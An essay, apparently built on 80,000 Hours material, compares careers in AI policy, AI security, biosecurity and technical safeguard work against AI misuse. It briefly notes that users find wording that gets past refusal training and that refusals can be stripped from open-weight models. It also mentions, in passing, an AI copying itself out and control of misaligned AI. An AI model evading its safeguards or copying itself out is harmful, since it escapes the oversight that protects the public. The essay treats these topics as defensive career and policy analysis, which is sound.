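Some safeguards work against both misuse and misalignment. Chaver expects much AI security work to help against rogue AI, hostile states and terrorists. Strong protection for model weights, for instance, keeps thieves out and makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. DNA screening could stop a dangerous order whether a person or an AI system placed it.

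Safeguards against misuse can also make another problem worse. Chaver acknowledges that tighter security might concentrate power or provoke a pre-emptive strike. Restricting the most capable models to a few vetted organisations makes them harder for terrorists to get, but it also gives those organisations an advantage over everyone else. The career guide calls for protection against AI-made bioweapons while "maintaining some balance of power" between the major actors, an aim that someone who thought only about misuse could easily overlook.

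### Criticisms of the framing

Some researchers object to the usual ways of dividing AI risks. The objections below are to these divisions in general, and none is a response to the 80,000 Hours profile.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that the categories of misuse and accident both direct attention to the last step before the harm, where a person behaves badly or a system fails. They proposed a third category, structural risk, for cases where AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. For example, suppose AI made it much easier to locate a country's hidden nuclear forces. Even if nobody had attacked and the AI was working as intended, a country that feared losing its ability to retaliate might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis.

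Part of the misuse profile is about structural risk, notably its warning that an arms race can weaken deterrence before anyone uses a weapon. Refusals and customer checks would do nothing about that, though arms control might. The best reply to Zwetsloot and Dafoe is that structural pressures still act through people's decisions, so a safeguard at the last step can work even when nobody knows how to end the rivalry. Almost any risk also has structural causes, so the category is too broad to tell someone which job to take. This reply is convincing for a lone terrorist but weaker for an arms race, in which each government may sincerely believe it is defending itself.

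The philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung make a different objection in *Misalignment or Misuse? The AGI Alignment Tradeoff* (2025). They take catastrophic misalignment seriously, but argue that aligned AGI would also be dangerous, because a system that reliably did what people wanted would be a powerful tool for anyone with harmful aims. They think many current alignment techniques, and likely improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. If so, someone who does alignment research to make AI safer could reduce the risk of misalignment while increasing the risk of misuse.

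Alignment need not mean obedience to every user, since companies also train models to refuse harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that alignment without extra misuse risk is possible in principle. But people can remove these refusals from an open-weight model, and whoever controls a model can decide what it refuses, which matters if the most likely misuser is a state. Leaving AI misaligned would keep the danger of losing control of it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung instead recommend making models more robust, developing ways to control AI systems that may be misaligned and, above all, good governance. Their argument is a reason to judge an alignment project partly by who would gain from its success, but it doesn't show that alignment work does more harm than good.

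In *AI as Normal Technology*, also from 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether the model is the right place to prevent misuse. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to tell whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, so they want the main defences to be outside the model, in places such as email filters and web browsers. For bioweapons, the equivalents would include DNA screening and the pandemic defences that 80,000 Hours recommends, such as testing waste water for new pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, many of the people who matter most for preventing misuse don't work on AI, and counts of AI safety staff are a poor guide to how neglected misuse is.

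Anthropic's difficulty in telling legitimate pathogen research from dangerous requests partly supports them. But email filters are useful even though they miss some fraud, whereas a single missed pathogen could start a pandemic. That risk is a strong reason to keep safeguards in the model as an extra barrier, even if they sometimes block honest scientists. It doesn't justify relying on those safeguards, because only the outside defences would remain once an attacker had an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

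## Choosing between policy, security, biosecurity and technical work

80,000 Hours' misuse profile recommends careers in AI governance and technical safety research. Two other kinds of work are at least as directly relevant to misuse. AI security protects AI systems from theft and sabotage, and biosecurity protects people from dangerous pathogens, whatever their source. 80,000 Hours published reviews of both in 2026.

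### Policy

Governments have gone furthest with export controls, one of the profile's five policy measures. When the profile came out, the US already limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use them in foreign data centres. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026) that the US now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

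Licensing of AI models exists in practice but not in law. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* (2026) recounts how the US government, citing national security, forced Anthropic to disable its Fable model a few days after release. The model returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats such interventions as de facto licensing.

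Liability is further behind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of them law, that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That wording seems to fit a model that misbehaves on its own better than one that helps a terrorist on request.

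International agreements so far impose few obligations. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no common risk limits, and neither the US nor China signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

Verification, the fifth measure, is still largely an engineering problem. Inspectors would need chips that report tampering or prove where they are, and ways to check what a data centre is training. Without verification, a treaty may achieve little. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, point out that the Soviet Union expanded its bioweapons programme as it signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons. The programme ran for two more decades and employed tens of thousands of scientists.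 The convention's support unit now has four staff.

Much of the work for newcomers is therefore writing rules and putting them into effect. The Commerce Department administers the chip controls, congressional committees draft bills, and research institutes study verification. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than ideas. It gives the example of the major opioid laws Congress passed in 2016 and 2018, which mainly addressed prescriptions. Deaths kept rising through 2022 as illegal fentanyl spread.

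Most federal jobs require US citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there. Many are partisan, and even a past donation to one party can shut someone out of posts that the other controls. 80,000 Hours considers fellowships among the best ways in, and generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because promotion is slow. State governments move faster and attract fewer applicants, though a federal law could override their work. In 2026 the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* advertised a post advising California's technology department on frontier AI safety, at $90,000–110,000 a year.

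The main doubt about policy work is whether anyone knows which policies to push for. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, a condensed version of the review that the profile recommends, says there is "still a lot of uncertainty" about the best strategies. A licensing law could repeat the mistake of the opioid laws if it covered American companies while attackers downloaded Chinese models. Governments are slow to reverse bad policies. 80,000 Hours also warns that a clumsy advocate could make AI safety a partisan cause or give the impression that somebody has the risks under control.

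### Security

A developer's safeguards work only while the developer controls where the model runs. Anthropic can monitor conversations and ban users because their requests pass through its systems. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without being monitored and retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. The thief would still need a lot of expensive chips, so stolen weights are most useful to states and well-funded criminals.

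RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024):

1. Amateur hackers fail.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets usually fail.
3. Criminal syndicates and malicious employees usually fail.
4. Routine operations by the most capable states usually fail.
5. Even those states' top-priority operations usually fail.

The last two levels are the most relevant to the profile's concern about states, and they are also the hardest to reach. The attacks can be simple. The AI security review mentions an employee who copies files to a personal account, as well as exotic methods such as inferring secrets from a chip's physical behaviour.

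80,000 Hours thinks that experienced security professionals can start applying for AI jobs right away. It expects most people to find learning enough about AI much easier than becoming good at security, because the AI knowledge is mostly conceptual while security requires years of practice at thinking like an attacker. Demand is greatest in infrastructure security, hardware and verification. Beginners can specialise in one narrow topic or join a research fellowship, but the review is much less encouraging for them. Anyone who takes this route should also expect little supervision, since many of the organisations are small and few of their staff have practical security experience.

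The claim about learning speed is plausible, though the review supports it with reasoning rather than data. Knowing what an employer wants to protect matters too. In a Forum discussion of an older 80,000 Hours review of information security by Jarrah Bloomfield, one commenter asked why altruistic organisations couldn't just hire ordinary contractors. Someone replied that one company had tried this because it wanted security to protect its mission, but the contractors wrote policies to reassure customers and told staff to follow them so as not to lose a sale.

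Open-weight models limit how much security work can reduce misuse. If an open-weight model matches a protected one a year later, protecting the weights delays most attackers by a year. That delay could be valuable if others use it to improve their defences, and it would matter most for the newest and most dangerous abilities. Security work also helps to contain misaligned AI, and that benefit doesn't depend on how far open-weight models lag behind protected ones.

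### Biosecurity

Scharfman and Strahle divide biosecurity into delaying an attack, detecting an outbreak, withstanding it and combating the disease. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a way to delay an attack. The companies that make the DNA compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. In 2006 the *Guardian* bought segments of smallpox DNA by post, and Canadian researchers later rebuilt an extinct poxvirus from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. A buyer might split an order among several companies, and software that looks for known pathogens could miss a sequence that AI had redesigned. The profile recommends that researchers use AI to improve the screening.

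Early detection can work against viruses that nobody has seen before. Laboratories would regularly sequence all the genetic material in wastewater and flag anything that was growing exponentially. Stockpiles of protective equipment would then keep essential workers safe while society carried on. Ultraviolet lamps, including far-UVC lamps, would disinfect the air in buildings. If these measures together brought the average number of people each patient infects below one, the outbreak would die out, even before a vaccine was ready.

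Much of this work needs people who can manufacture, sell and install things. 80,000 Hours says in its 2026 career guide that biosecurity most needs people who can build organisations and engineer equipment, and that "you don't need to be a biologist". Its *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity* (2026) says the field is shorter of such people than AI safety is because many of its ideas are ready to scale up, several require mass production, and healthcare is so slow and heavily regulated that a good manager might cut weeks from a six-month wait. For instance, after scientists had developed the R21 malaria vaccine, problems with financing, public communication and training held it back.

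The review says biologists are still needed, especially those with skills in virology, laboratory work or computational biology. A PhD isn't always necessary. Cassidy Nelson and Georgia Ray didn't have PhDs when they contributed research to recommendations that influenced the Biden administration's biodefence priorities. The review suggests starting with conversations, courses and fellowships, several of which now combine AI and biosecurity.

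Biosecurity work doesn't address cyberweapons or weapons that nobody has invented yet, and a typical job in the field may do little about engineered pandemics either. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* says that relatively few people in the wider field work specifically on them, so a newcomer has to choose an employer and project carefully. For someone unsure about AI, though, biosecurity is a safer choice than the other three routes, because better masks and cleaner air would save lives in a natural pandemic even if AI were never misused.

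### Technical work

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users often find wording that gets past the training. Separate monitoring software can check questions and answers, or look across many conversations for someone who has split a weapons project into innocent-looking pieces. A third safeguard is to restrict access by identity, so that a vaccine researcher who has passed a background check could use abilities that the company withholds from everyone else. With all three, tighter rules stop more attackers but also obstruct more honest scientists.

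Most of these jobs involve programming and machine learning research, and many are at the companies that own the models. Independent groups and government institutes also employ people to attack the safeguards and report the weaknesses. For people early in their careers, 80,000 Hours recommends research fellowships such as MATS, Astra and SPAR, which let them try the work before committing to it.

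The profile links to technical safety research, but much of that field studies misalignment, so a reader who follows the link could easily end up working on a problem other than misuse. Someone who wants to reduce misuse should ask whether a project would stop a person from causing harm with a model that understands their instructions perfectly. Even successful technical work on misuse protects only models that the developer controls.

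### Which attackers each route would stop

| Work | Attackers it hinders | Weapons | Helps against open-weight models? | Reduces loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | States and small groups, depending on the measure | All | Partly: rules can limit chips and future releases | Yes, if rules also cover dangerous training and deployment |
| AI security | States and criminals who would steal a model | All | No, apart from work on verification and chips | Yes, by containing misaligned AI |
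| DNA screening | Mainly small groups | Biological | Yes | Slightly |
| Detection, protective equipment and clean air | Anyone who releases a pathogen | Biological | Yes | Slightly |
| Refusals, monitoring and restricted access | Mainly small groups | All | No: users can remove refusals and avoid monitoring | Partly, through monitoring |

According to the profile, powerful states are the actors most likely to have AI that can create new weapons, but the technical measures it proposes would mostly hinder small groups. A government with its own AI company can decide what the company's models refuse, and one with its own laboratories can make DNA instead of ordering it from a supplier. Treaties could restrain such a government if they include working verification. Security could stop a government that lacks a leading model from stealing one.

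Detection and protective equipment work against both kinds of attacker, which is a strong argument for biosecurity. They could also make an attack more attractive to a state that protected only its own people. The Soviet Union stockpiled vaccines for its population while turning smallpox into a weapon. The equipment is still worth having, but this risk is a reason to make it cheap and share it widely.

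For a reader who worries more about terrorists, work on DNA screening and on safeguards for commercial models ranks higher, because a small group is more likely to depend on a company for its DNA or its AI.

### Dangerous knowledge and AI companies

Some work against misuse produces information that attackers could use. Urbina and colleagues (2022), whom the profile cites, showed in a computer experiment that AI drug-discovery tools could also design biochemical weapons. Defenders learn about the threat from such a demonstration, but attackers also learn that the method works. A biologist who finds a sequence that DNA screening misses faces the same problem, and should usually tell the screening companies privately rather than publish it.

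Bloomfield lists harmful genetic sequences and powerful AI among the secrets that security specialists could protect, so security engineers can be useful in biosecurity as well as in AI. An organisation studying dangerous biology should have good security before it collects sensitive material, since its files could be worth stealing.

Working at an AI company is more controversial. 80,000 Hours includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among its top employers for AI security. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, objects that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to such companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. People do move between the movement and these companies. Carlsmith (2025), for example, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* a move from the funder now called Coefficient Giving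 to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's models. A salary, shares and friendly colleagues could make it harder for someone who takes such a job to criticise the employer or leave.

Bloomfield's review, which predates Williams's article, partly answers this by arguing that preventing attacks generally makes the world safer, even if the organisation attacked may not be doing good overall, because much of the harm from a hack falls on others. This is convincing for a job that keeps model weights away from a hostile state, since the stolen model would be dangerous whether or not the company should have built it.

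The reply is weaker for other jobs. A safeguards researcher might help a company release a more powerful model sooner, and people outside the company may be unable to tell whether the safeguards justified the release. Bloomfield also warns that some organisations want security mainly to satisfy regulators, which leaves their specialists with little influence. Before accepting a job, a candidate could ask whether the security team has ever delayed a release, and could decide what would make them resign. People who find the conflict of interest too great can do similar work at the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or RAND.

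### Personal fit and three readers

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* treats a person's impact as the career's average impact multiplied by how well the career suits that person. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* quotes a study of leaders in several fields, which concluded that the most productive contributor is usually about 100 times as prolific as the least. This is only indirect evidence of how much fit matters, because it compares the extremes among different people, whereas someone choosing a career needs to compare two jobs for the same person.

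Other figures from the study suggest a smaller but still large effect. The top 10% of performers made about half of the contributions and the bottom 50% made about 15%, so the average member of the top group produced roughly 17 times as much as the average member of the bottom half. Some of that was luck, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and producing more doesn't always do more good. But nobody has shown that any of these four routes is even five times as valuable as another, so fit is a sensible way to choose between them.

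An experienced security engineer has the easiest decision, because they already have the scarcer skill and could apply for AI security jobs now while learning about AI in the evenings. Chaver estimates that the field has the equivalent of only 40 to 60 full-time workers, so another capable person would make a noticeable difference. An engineer mainly worried about misuse by states should look for work on protecting model weights or, with a background in chips or cryptography, on verification. One mainly worried about terrorists might do more good by securing a DNA company or a laboratory that holds dangerous sequences.

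For a policy graduate, citizenship matters more than any ranking of the five measures. An American could apply for a fellowship, a junior think-tank post or a state government job, and would benefit from knowing one subject well, such as export controls or biosecurity. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Public ties to the movement could therefore count against an applicant for a political post, though they would matter less in many research jobs. Someone without US citizenship has fewer options in Washington but can still do research. In the summer of 2026, the *Opportunities Board* listed a GovAI fellowship open in London as well as Washington, with a London salary of £84,000–103,500.

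Retraining as an organiser or engineer would usually be a mistake for a laboratory biologist, even if biosecurity needs those people most. A good virologist may still contribute far more than a mediocre manager. Detection systems need people who understand genetic sequences, and AI companies and government institutes need people who can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work. Testing models in this way suits biologists who are comfortable keeping their most interesting results secret.

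The biologist can find out which of these jobs fits without leaving their current one. 80,000 Hours suggests reading for a few hours, talking to people in the field, then spending one to four weeks on a small project before committing to anything longer. In the evidence it cites, even the best hiring methods correlate with later performance at only about 0.4, so a short trial is likely to teach the biologist more than another month of comparing career reviews.
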